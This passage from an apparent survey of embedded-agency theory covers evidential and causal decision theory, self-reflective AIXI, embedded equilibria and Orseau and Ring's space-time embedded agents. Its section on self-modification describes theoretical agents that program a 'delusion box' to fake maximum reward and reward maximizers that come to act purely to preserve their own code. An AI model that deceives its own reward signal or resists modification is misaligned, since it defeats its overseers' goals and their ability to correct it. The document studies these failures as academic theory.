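$$\text{cooperate: } 3p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

Cooperating is better when $3p > 5 - 4p$, which means $p$ is above 5/7 (about 71%). At $p = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At $p = 0.6$, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. Two exact copies that know they are copies both cooperate and each get 3.

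Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the agent's choice is evidence of what its twin does but doesn't cause it, so the agent would get more by defecting whatever the twin does. Evidential theorists answer that twins who follow their theory each get three times as much as twins who follow causal decision theory.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, favors evidential decision theory for embedded agents. It argues that causal decision theory is correct for an agent outside the system it models. On this view, an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the system, so treating its choices as interventions from outside makes it ignore evidence about others like it. This seems too quick, because people often ask what one part of a system causes in another without supposing any outside intervention. But the argument does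 show that AIXI's boundary between agent and environment makes causal decision theory look more natural than it otherwise might.

A third theory, *functional decision theory*, also recommends cooperation. Under it, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the algorithm that both twins run. However, the agent must then work out what would be true if a deterministic program had a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of that. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent uncertain which program it is. When it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which programs like it cooperate, using only Bayes' rule.

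### Self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025, Wyeth combined the single joint mixture of joint AIXI with the reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. He calls the result *self-reflective AIXI*. Let $\rho$ be the reflective Solomonoff mixture over whole histories of actions and percepts. After the history $h$, the agent takes the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\sum_{i \geq t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h a\Big]$$

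The agent conditions on its present action, so this is a form of evidential decision theory. It does not condition on a plan for its later actions, which $\rho$ predicts along with everything else. The policy is again a program that uses the oracle, so if the world is such a program too, $\rho$ contains the true combination of agent and world. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs, which was not guaranteed for Joint AIXI.

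Conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability, which is always possible because $\rho$ gives every finite history a positive probability. Even if the agent reads its own source code, it never becomes so certain of what it will do that another action gets probability zero. Wyeth leaves open how the agent behaves when learning drives the probability of some action very close to zero.

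One might expect the joint mixture to make self-reflective AIXI very different from Self-AIXI. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the difference is surprisingly small. Write $\xi^\zeta(h)$ for the probability of the history $h$ when $\zeta$ chooses the actions and $\xi$ the percepts. Then there are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that for every history,

$$\rho(h) \geq c_1\, \xi^\zeta(h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \xi^\zeta(h) \geq c_2\, \rho(h)$$

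The first inequality holds because the hypotheses in $\rho$ include a program that alternates between $\zeta$ and $\xi$. The second holds because a program with the oracle can compute $\rho$'s prediction of the next percept from the history and the latest action, so the hypotheses in $\xi$ include an environment whose percepts follow $\rho$'s predictions. Likewise, the hypotheses in $\zeta$ include a policy whose actions follow $\rho$'s predictions. Multiplying the prior weights of this environment and policy gives $c_2$. The argument for the second inequality fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its conditional predictions are harder to compute than its hypotheses.

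If $c_2$ is $2^{-100}$, the two separate mixtures together lose at most 100 bits more than the joint one on any history, however long. Wyeth concludes that the choice between them is only an inductive bias. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows by example how an agent with separate beliefs can imitate an evidential one. The agent's hypotheses about the world include an environment that copies the agent's move and reports it as the opponent's. If the agent gives this environment enough weight, it will cooperate with its twin. It wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the twin's, but no history of matching moves will contradict this belief.

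A constant number of bits matters little over a long life, but it can determine the outcome of a single meeting with a twin, because no later evidence arrives to correct the prior. So the joint mixture can still matter for cooperation despite Wyeth's result. Wyeth expects that cooperation between copies would also need a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle, which he has not studied.

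### Corrupted actions

Self-reflective AIXI learns to avoid the radioactive room without a patch. The accidents there are part of the action sequence $\rho$ learns from, so after some visits $\rho$ predicts them. At the door, the agent therefore values the room at 2 and the corridor at 3, and stays out.

Self-reflective AIXI does less well when something always swaps left and right on the way to the motors. Hardened AIXI, which records the actions it chose and not the ones that came out, learns to choose right when going left is better. Self-reflective AIXI evaluates the action that comes out, so it selects left and the robot goes right. Wyeth thinks this is a fairly reasonable answer, because a decision theory should tell us which action we want to happen if we are in control, though an engineer whose robot has crossed wires would probably prefer hardened AIXI.

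Wyeth also gives conditions under which the agent learns to act well despite corruption. If the environment, the policy and the corruption are all computable with the oracle, and every action has at least a fixed probability $\delta > 0$ of being executed after corruption, then the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value. This value accounts for the corruption of later actions, and in the limit the agent selects an action that is nearly the best by this measure.

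The chance $\delta$ matters because it makes the agent try every action by accident. Without it, an agent that predicts itself can remain wrong about what it would do.

### Sink or swim

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor gave Wyeth an example of the problem. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

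Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. If the agent jumped, it would compare 1 with 0 and swim. But on the shore it predicts its later action instead of choosing it. If it expects to swim with probability 0.4, it values jumping at 0.4 and stays. It learns nothing about what it would do in the water by staying, so its estimate never changes. It would have jumped if that probability had been above 0.5.

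AIXI jumps at once because it plans to swim and assumes it will. The same assumption sends it back into the radioactive room. In both cases, a self-predicting agent predicts that it may do the wrong thing after its next step. This prediction is right about the room and wrong about the water, but the agent can't tell from the prediction alone whether it is right. Wyeth thinks the trade-off may be inherent. An agent that plans all its future actions can't allow for losing control of them, while an agent that predicts them may doubt itself without cause.

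Catt and colleagues excluded such cases with an assumption called the *sensibly off-policy* condition. Let $V^*(h)$ be the best value achievable after the history $h$ according to the agent's beliefs about the world, and let $V(h)$ be the value it expects given its predictions of its own actions. The gap $\Delta(h) = V^*(h) - V(h)$ measures how much the agent expects to lose through its own future mistakes. In the version for a joint mixture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the condition requires that from some time on,

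$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a} \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid h a)\, \Delta(hae)\Big] \;\leq\; (1+\alpha)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big]$$

for some positive $\alpha$ below $1/\gamma - 1$. The left side uses the action with the largest gap after it, and the right side uses the action that the agent actually takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left side can exceed the right by at most about 11%.

On the shore, the gap after jumping is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. If the chance to jump comes only once, the gap after staying is zero, so the inequality fails at that step whatever $\alpha$ is. To satisfy it, the agent would already have to know that it would swim. Wyeth calls the condition inscrutable and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

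### A theorem about self-trust and its gap

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one. If an agent is certain of its whole policy, including what it would do after actions it never takes, then one-step planning gives the same result as planning to the end. At each point, the agent picks the best action given correct expectations of its later ones, and such a policy is optimal. Wyeth's theorem was meant to show that a nearly certain agent is nearly optimal. In a deterministic environment, for every $\varepsilon$ there would be a $\delta$ such that an agent assigning probability at least $1-\delta$ to "this environment, with me following my actual policy" gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value.

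Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and says he doesn't think it is true as stated. The proof replaces the agent's expected future reward with a series of maxima over its later actions. But the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take, which makes the replacement wrong.

In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its actual policy, which is to stay on the shore, and to swim if it is ever in the water. To evaluate jumping, it conditions on having jumped. Its actual policy never jumps, so that hypothesis is ruled out and all the weight moves to the hypotheses that held the remaining 1%. If agents who jump drown 60% of the time under those hypotheses, jumping is worth 0.4 and the agent stays. Being confident and correct about its own policy did not help, because the agent lost that belief when it considered deviating from the policy.

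Wyeth thinks that cooperative oracles might repair the proof.

### How copies come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues published a version of these agents in November 2025. They call a complete combination of agent and environment a *universe*, and their agents hold beliefs about which universe they inhabit. As in self-reflective AIXI, every action and percept changes the weights of all the hypotheses. The agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead, a growing number, or all the way to the end, and in each case they evaluate an action by conditioning on it.

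The paper gives particular attention to beliefs that link the agent's policy to its surroundings. Such links are common in practice, since AI systems may share a base model, animals share genes, and unrelated agents may arrive at the same solution to a problem. The authors measure the link in a universe made of the policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

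where $w$ is the prior. If $S$ is zero for every pair, the agent's own actions tell it nothing about the world, and it behaves like an ordinary agent with separate beliefs.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always contains such links, on every universal machine, and that some pairs have an arbitrarily large $S$. This is because shared parts need to be described only once. Two copies of a 100-bit program take little more than 100 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 200. Meulemans and colleagues therefore argue that the prior should give copies a large weight.

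That conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports. A universe with two copies of the same program is far more probable than a universe with any particular pair of unrelated programs, but there are vastly more unrelated pairs. Summing over all of them largely removes the advantage, and what remains depends on the choice of universal machine.

A large weight may not be necessary, though. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. The payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, so each assigns some probability to facing a copy and the rest to facing an opponent whose policy is drawn independently from the same prior over policies. An agent then does better by cooperating exactly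 when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose each starts with a 10% belief in a copy. Both defect at first and see matching moves. Let $m$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect for this long against a defector. If the players are copies, one draw explains both sets of moves, with probability $m$. Independent players need two such draws, with probability $m^2$. The probability of a copy is now

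$$\frac{0.1\,m}{0.1\,m + 0.9\,m^2} = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,m}$$

which passes one half when $m$ falls below 1/9. From that round on, both cooperate forever. What convinces them is a long enough run of betraying each other at the same moments. But if policies that never stop defecting hold more than 1/9 of the prior, $m$ stays too high and the agents defect forever.

### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player could gain by defecting if the other still cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium that do not assume the other player's choice stays fixed.

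In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, which may link the other players' actions to its own. The beliefs must also predict what actually happens. For the twins, suppose each believes that both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. However small $\varepsilon$ is, an agent that considers defecting concludes that its twin would defect too. With the payoffs from the first example, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Both agents cooperate, so nothing contradicts their beliefs.

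An *embedded equilibrium* replaces these private beliefs about deviations with one common rule for what the others would do if an agent acted differently. If the rule is that they would act as before, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If the rule is that a twin always copies the agent, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and mutual defection is not. The equilibria therefore depend mostly on the rule, which the definition does not determine.

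The paper proves convergence results in the style of Kalai and Lehrer. In repeated games where every agent sees the moves and knows its own payoffs, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all start with the same mixture, their play also comes to resemble an approximate embedded equilibrium.

These results are much less informative when agents must also learn the rewards. The paper shows that, with suitably dogmatic beliefs, any set of deterministic policies in any environment is a subjective embedded equilibrium. It adds that linked beliefs could make this problem worse, because an embedded agent can also treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

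### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues first use a reflective oracle to give these agents a grain of truth. With it, they can build agents that plan to the end and still belong to their own hypothesis class. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which removes one of the reflective oracle's drawbacks.

A reflective oracle answers questions about any program that uses it, and it fills in arbitrary predictions for programs that never halt. The new oracle answers questions about only one thing, the mixture $\rho$ over all programs in a restricted class that use this same oracle. A query consists of a bit $b$, a threshold $p$ and a history $h$, and the oracle must satisfy

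$$\rho(b \mid h) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes}, \qquad\qquad \rho(b \mid h) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}$$

Like a reflective oracle, it may answer at random in a tie, and its definition is circular. The authors nevertheless prove that a consistent oracle exists, though they do not know whether it is unique for a given prior.

Under the new oracle, a program that never prints anything adds nothing to the probability of either bit, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. The oracle's arbitrary choice of output for such a program can therefore no longer make an agent expect disaster from a harmless action, though a program that actually predicts disaster still can.

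This has two drawbacks. The oracle is specific to one prior, so all agents that use it must start with the same beliefs, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Agents must also still share an oracle to predict one another consistently, which the paper describes as a kind of precomputed consistency.

Before each output bit, a program must also set a maximum number of oracle queries, which it computes without consulting the oracle. It can still find $\rho$'s predictions to any fixed accuracy, because binary search needs a known number of queries. But exact planning with an unlimited horizon may need infinitely many, so the agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, with a small error. The horizon can grow and the error can shrink over time on a computable schedule. An agent of this kind can provably run within the query limit, and a universe containing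 several of them provably belongs to the hypothesis class if the rest of the universe also keeps to the limit.

Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in neural networks that learn to predict sequences of actions and observations. Such a network can predict agents that are predicting one another without simulating the whole regress of predictions. But real networks are unlikely to have a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the theory holds without one.

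### Why a fixed planning depth is not enough

Planning several steps ahead doesn't always free an agent from the trap on the island. An agent that plans two steps ahead chooses both the jump and the first stroke, so it expects to swim. But if the crossing takes more decisions than the plan covers, the agent has to predict what it will do partway across. If it gives itself a 40% chance of carrying on from there, it stays on the shore as before.

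Catt and colleagues conjectured that the sensibly off-policy condition holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes, except perhaps a few exotic ones. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for the most important class. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a universal machine for which an agent with a Solomonoff prior never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The theorem covers self-predicting agents with any oracle or none, and with joint or separate beliefs, so it applies to Self-AIXI. They credit Wyeth with pointing out Self-AIXI's failure at about the same time, without a full proof.

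The construction uses a dogmatic prior, so it depends on a badly chosen universal machine. A better machine might avoid the trap in that environment. But researchers usually hope for results that hold on every universal machine, and the construction rules those out for these agents.

The paper also proves that convergence no longer needs the condition if the planning horizon grows without limit and the approximation error shrinks to zero. A swim of any fixed length eventually fits inside the plan. But with a longer horizon, the agent treats more of its future actions as free choices. The paper's agent that plans to the end ignores its predictions of its own actions when it chooses, so it would go back into the radioactive room.

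## Space-time embedded intelligence: an agent computed by its environment

Every agent discussed so far depends on something outside the world it acts in. AIXI has an unlimited computer that nothing can break, and its reflective variants have an oracle. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) puts the whole agent inside the environment, as a string of bits that the environment runs and can also overwrite.

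They reached this model in stages. Three companion papers from 2011 and 2012 opened the agent's code, its inputs and its memory to change.

### Code, inputs and memories within reach

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code and let the agent rewrite it. Their test case was the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's wiki describes as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, on the condition that it make itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A reward maximizer accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it can no longer recover.

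Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concluded that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present *utility function* (the rule that scores histories). Such an agent refuses a change that would make it content with doing nothing, because its present utility function gives doing nothing a low score. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proves that an agent with unlimited computing power outside its environment has no reason to replace its policy, because that policy is already the best available after every history.

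Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to change what it perceives. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step without the box and assigns probability $p$ to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, because a working box can display the maximum reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most $0.5p + (1-p)$. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time $p$ passes 2/3.

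An agent with a fixed goal programs the box to show the goal achieved, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions programs it to show something predictable. Of the four types that Ring and Orseau compare, only the *knowledge-seeking agent*, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it made up. They conclude that this type may be the best basis for general AI. That seems too great a sacrifice for avoiding self-deception, since an agent that wants only information has no reason to do anything else people want. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, so that faking a camera image does not increase utility.

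In the second half of the paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. A reward maximizer with a delusion box can already give itself the maximum reward, so it can only lose reward by losing the program that does this. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case where the environment either leaves the program alone or replaces it with a simple one that always shows itself a reward of zero. The agent then gets full reward exactly as long as its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. In some worlds such an agent stops exploring. If an action might lead the environment to delete its program for a step, the agent may never try that action again, even after the danger has passed.

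The environment can also tamper with the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the agent knows only what its memory holds, and the environment writes that memory. The agent can sometimes detect a forgery because the record contains an action it would never have taken. But suppose the environment lets the agent act for 100 steps, erases the last 50, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats this forever. The agent would take every action in the record given the observations before it, so it sees no sign of tampering.

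A trustworthy clock would let the agent detect the missing steps, but not a false past of the right length. In some environments, a reward maximizer eventually behaves in a way that a program can predict, which lets the environment write such a past. Orseau and Ring argue that this can work only finitely often on a knowledge-seeking agent because its behaviour is too unpredictable, though they acknowledge a gap in the argument.

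"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" also proves that a random agent can do better than every deterministic one. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. The environment records which action the agent takes in that state, and from then on gives a reward of 1 only when the agent takes the other action. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same state, so it never earns a reward, while an agent that flips a coin earns 1 half the time.

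Hibbard thinks an agent is in a hopeless position if its whole memory can be changed. He suggests a more realistic case in which a small part of the memory is secure, and the agent can keep keys there for codes that reveal any change to the rest. The environment can also help an agent remember. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations, which it calls artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In the paper's experiments, agents that could see spatial paths needed less memory to learn a good policy.

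<br>

### From the best policy to the best program

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* starts from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg developed from AIXI. It scores a policy $\pi$ by its average performance over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

$V_\nu^\pi$ is the total reward, limited to 1, that $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$, and the weights favour simple environments as before. AIXI has the highest score by construction, but the measure does not include how long a policy takes to compute. Orseau and Ring point out that an agent built to this specification would compute forever and never act.

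In 1995, before Hutter defined AIXI, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had proposed a standard without this flaw, called *bounded optimality*. It begins with a particular machine $M$ and considers only the programs that $M$ can run. At each step, the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has not chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program carries on thinking. The bounded-optimal program is

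$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} \sum_q p(q)\, u\big(h(\pi, q)\big)$$

where $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs for $M$, $p(q)$ is the probability of environment $q$, $h(\pi,q)$ is the history that results when $\pi$ runs in $q$, and $u$ is its utility.

Suppose the best action at each moment is worth 1, a rule of thumb finds one worth 0.6, and the default action is worth 0. A program that needs five steps to find the best action, and takes the default until then, earns 1 over those steps, while the rule of thumb earns 3. Bounded optimality therefore selects the rule of thumb. No program has to work out whether further thought is worthwhile, because the comparison between programs already accounts for the time spent thinking.

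Orseau and Ring combine Legg's broad mixture of environments with an agent limited to a fixed number of computing steps per interaction and a fixed number of bits for both its code and its working memory. At each step, the agent's program outputs an action and the program that will replace it. It receives only the latest observation, so it must store any information needed later in its replacement.

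The definition of this agent is not computable, but the agent itself is an ordinary program that runs within the limits, whereas AIXI itself is not computable.

### Moving the code into the environment

The merged agent still runs on a machine that nothing can modify. In the next step, *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment. The current program $\pi_t$ proposes a successor $\pi'_t$, and the environment determines the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that runs next. It may leave $\pi'_t$ unchanged, change a few bits or erase everything.

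At first the agent also sends an action and receives an observation. But once the environment can read and write the agent's memory, it can find a motor command among the bits of $\pi'_t$ and write a camera image into the bits of $\pi_{t+1}$. The separate channels are then redundant, and Orseau and Ring drop them. If $h$ is the record of earlier programs and proposals, the value of having program $\pi_t$ is

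$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\,\pi_t\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h\,\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1},\, h\,\pi_t\pi'_t)\big]$$

The first sum averages over what the program might propose, and the second over what the environment might do with the proposal. Unlike AIXI, the agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or better code.

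If an environment can read an agent's code, then for any reinforcement learner there is an environment that gives that particular program a reward of 0 forever and every other program a reward of 1 forever. So no reinforcement learner is asymptotically as good as every other in all environments.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that even in the ordinary framework, where the environment cannot read an agent's code, no agent satisfies a strong version of asymptotic optimality. Some incomputable agents satisfy a weaker version, depending on how they discount the future. Two programs that always act alike receive the same reward in that framework, but in the space-time embedded one, a difference in a line of code that never runs can give one program the maximum reward and the other none.

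This means that no program is best in every environment, but it has much less effect on average performance across environments. An environment that singles out one 1,000-bit program usually needs about 1,000 bits to identify it, so a simplicity-weighted mixture gives that environment a weight of around $2^{-1000}$. Environments that penalize a whole category, such as all programs longer than 1,000 bits, have much shorter descriptions and would affect the average more.

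### Letting the environment run the agent

A space-embedded agent still gets its computation for free. In the equation above, $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is the result of running the program to the end on an outside device, however long that takes. *Space-time embedding* removes this device by replacing $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ with a probability $\rho'(\pi'_t \mid h\,\pi_t)$ supplied by the environment. The environment now runs the program and then does whatever else it does to the bits. Orseau and Ring combine these two operations into one step, which leaves a single sequence of states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ and this definition:

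$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, including its code, its memory and anything the environment has written there. $\Pi$ is the set of all such contents.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of contents before time $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including it.
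- $\rho$ gives the probability of each next content. It stands for the laws of the world, or for the best available estimate of them. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture adjusted for everything people already know.
- $u$ scores the sequence so far, from 0 to 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of time $t$. The weights have a finite sum.
- $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of initial programs with at most $\tilde l$ bits.

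Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the value without recursion, as the expected sum of $\gamma_t u$ over all times.

This definition has no time limit because the environment already imposes one: a program that computes for too long may be destroyed before it finishes. The definition still needs a length limit because nothing else restricts the length of the initial program, $\pi_1$. With infinitely many possible environments, adding instructions might always help, so the best program could be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to $\pi_1$, and the agent may grow afterwards if the environment allows it. Hibbard notes that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

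In the example of the robot that kept returning to the radioactive room, the radiation is part of $\rho$, and a program that stays in the corridor scores higher than one that keeps going in. The robot does not need to understand radiation for this to work, but somebody has to know enough about $\rho$ to compare the programs.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells, each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial program is a square of cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. The square contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 afterwards.

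The danger comes from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can wreck what they hit. The best initial square is the one whose heart has the longest expected survival, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. That square may have to detect and respond to gliders, and if it is large enough, it may have to learn.

Let the step $t$ after launch have weight $(1/2)^t$, so the weights sum to 1. If a program's heart survives each step with probability $s$, the program scores

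$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^t s^t = \frac{s/2}{1 - s/2}$$

For $s = 0.9$ this is $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82. For $s = 0.5$ it is $0.25/0.75$, or about 0.33. A program that was never hit would score 1.

The weights can change which program is best. Suppose another program spends three steps building a shield. It survives each of these steps with probability 0.7 and every later step with probability 0.99. Under the weights above, it scores about 0.56, compared with 0.82 for the program with $s = 0.9$. If the weights fall more slowly, in proportion to $0.99^t$ and still summing to 1, the shield builder scores about 0.18 and the program with $s = 0.9$ about 0.08.

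The utility function and the weights belong to the definition, and the winning program in the square need not represent them or the heart's importance. The agent's edges may not last, because after a few steps its cells have mixed with their surroundings and the heart may have drifted elsewhere. Orseau and Ring therefore describe later states $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which could be the whole grid. The framework lets one ask where an agent ends and when it has died, but the answers depend on which part of the world one counts as the agent.

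### Who does the maximizing

AIXI maximizes every time it acts, whereas space-time embedded intelligence maximizes only once, over the initial program, and whoever writes that program has to do it. After that, the environment simply runs. Orseau and Ring accept that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

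The programmers compare programs as though they stood outside the world and could insert any program they liked, just as AIXI compares actions. Suppose two similar teams are about to launch programs into the same world, and each would do better if both launched cooperative ones. One team's choice of $\pi_1$ is evidence about the other's choice if $\rho(\pi_2 \mid \pi_1)$ comes from a joint distribution over everything, as in evidential decision theory, but not if $\pi_1$ is an input from outside. Leuenberger takes the first reading and applies Bayes' rule to the agent's present state. Orseau and Ring's definition is compatible with both readings, so the dispute about twins in the prisoner's dilemma arises again for the agent's designers.

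An embedded agent that calculates the effects of its actions must include the effects of the calculation itself, which creates a problem of self-reference. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring every program and selecting the best one. That program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works in its world.

That is a sound definition of the best program, but people cannot find a good program by scoring them all. They may have to build an agent that reasons about its successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies such an agent in a simplified version of the framework. The agent has a safe fallback action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the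 fallback. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement, works on nearly the same principle.

Suppose a suggestion would turn the agent into a new version with the same design. The agent knows that the new version will act only on proofs, so it needs to show that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same axioms, the agent would have to prove from those axioms that they are sound, and by theorems of Gödel and Löb this is possible only if the axioms are inconsistent. The argument therefore fails with the standard axioms of set theory, and the agent cannot use it to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

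Simply granting the agent this trust leads to the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. Every version reasons like this, so none of them ever presses the button.

One partial solution uses a sequence of axiom systems, each of which trusts the one below it. An agent that starts with the seventh system can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. A better solution uses an infinite sequence in which each system trusts the next one, but only about claims that a program can check for any given period, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time $t$". Comparisons of discounted utility can take this form if the utilities are computable, so an agent using this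 sequence can justify rewrites indefinitely.

Orseau and Ring's definition avoids the paradox because a program that presses the button scores higher than one that never does. But the definition doesn't indicate how the higher-scoring program would reason.

### Does the definition assume too little?

Orseau and Ring say their equation "precisely represents the goal of those attempting to build an Artificial General Intelligence". It describes the engineers' position well, since they can write only a limited number of bits and the environment determines what happens to those bits afterwards. However, the equation doesn't specify the goal itself, $u$.

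Hibbard considers the framework elegant and says it can express any way of embedding an agent in a world, but he objects that it provides no way to compute $\rho$. AIXI's mixture becomes more accurate as percepts arrive, whereas this framework has no separate observations from which to learn. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$, the universe we live in.

Hibbard proposes an agent that models itself instead. It calculates the value of its past actions, treats those values as further observations, and learns from them to predict the value of its next action. If extra computing power was followed by better results in the past, the agent can value a faster processor without simulating what it would do with one. This approach gives up much of the framework's generality, and because the agent learns from its own record, it still needs some experience of damage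 before it can learn that an anvil is dangerous.

To Wyeth and Hutter, the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes too few assumptions to convince them that it is a useful theory of intelligence. In the Game of Life, for example, small patterns called eaters absorb a glider arriving at the right angle and then return to their original shape. If gliders came from only a few directions, the best initial square might be a heart behind a row of eaters. This square would be the optimal agent even though it would perceive and learn nothing. Whether $\pi^*$ is intelligent depends entirely on $\rho$ and $u$, and the framework specifies almost nothing about either.

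The convergence theorems for AIXI assume a stream of percepts and a realizable learning problem. Without such assumptions, there is little to prove about a space-time embedded agent except that it scores at least as well as the alternatives.

### Adding structure back

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) keep the agent inside the environment's computation but restore enough structure to prove more results. They want to explain why some agents should never stop learning. Researchers often answer that the world is bigger than the agent and then impose an artificial limit on the agent's size, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the agent's being embedded in its environment.

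"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" requires the environment to be *universal*, meaning that it can run any algorithm, and *local*, meaning that the same rule updates every cell using only a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life meets both conditions. Locality lets us separate a region from the rest of the world. Predicting a cell one step ahead requires knowing its eight neighbours, and predicting it two steps ahead requires knowing the 24 cells around it.

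The agent is an *automaton* that occupies a finite set of cells. Some cells hold its inputs, some its outputs and the rest its internal state. If the inputs contain everything from outside that can affect the internal state over a given number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, acting in a world that it only partly observes. The usual boundary between agent and environment can therefore be proved to exist for certain regions of the world. A second result limits the automaton's capacity to what its internal cells can hold, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour, however well it learns.

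The agent's objective also differs from Orseau and Ring's open-ended utility. Lewandowski and colleagues propose *interactivity*, which measures how much an agent's past helps to describe its future:

$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

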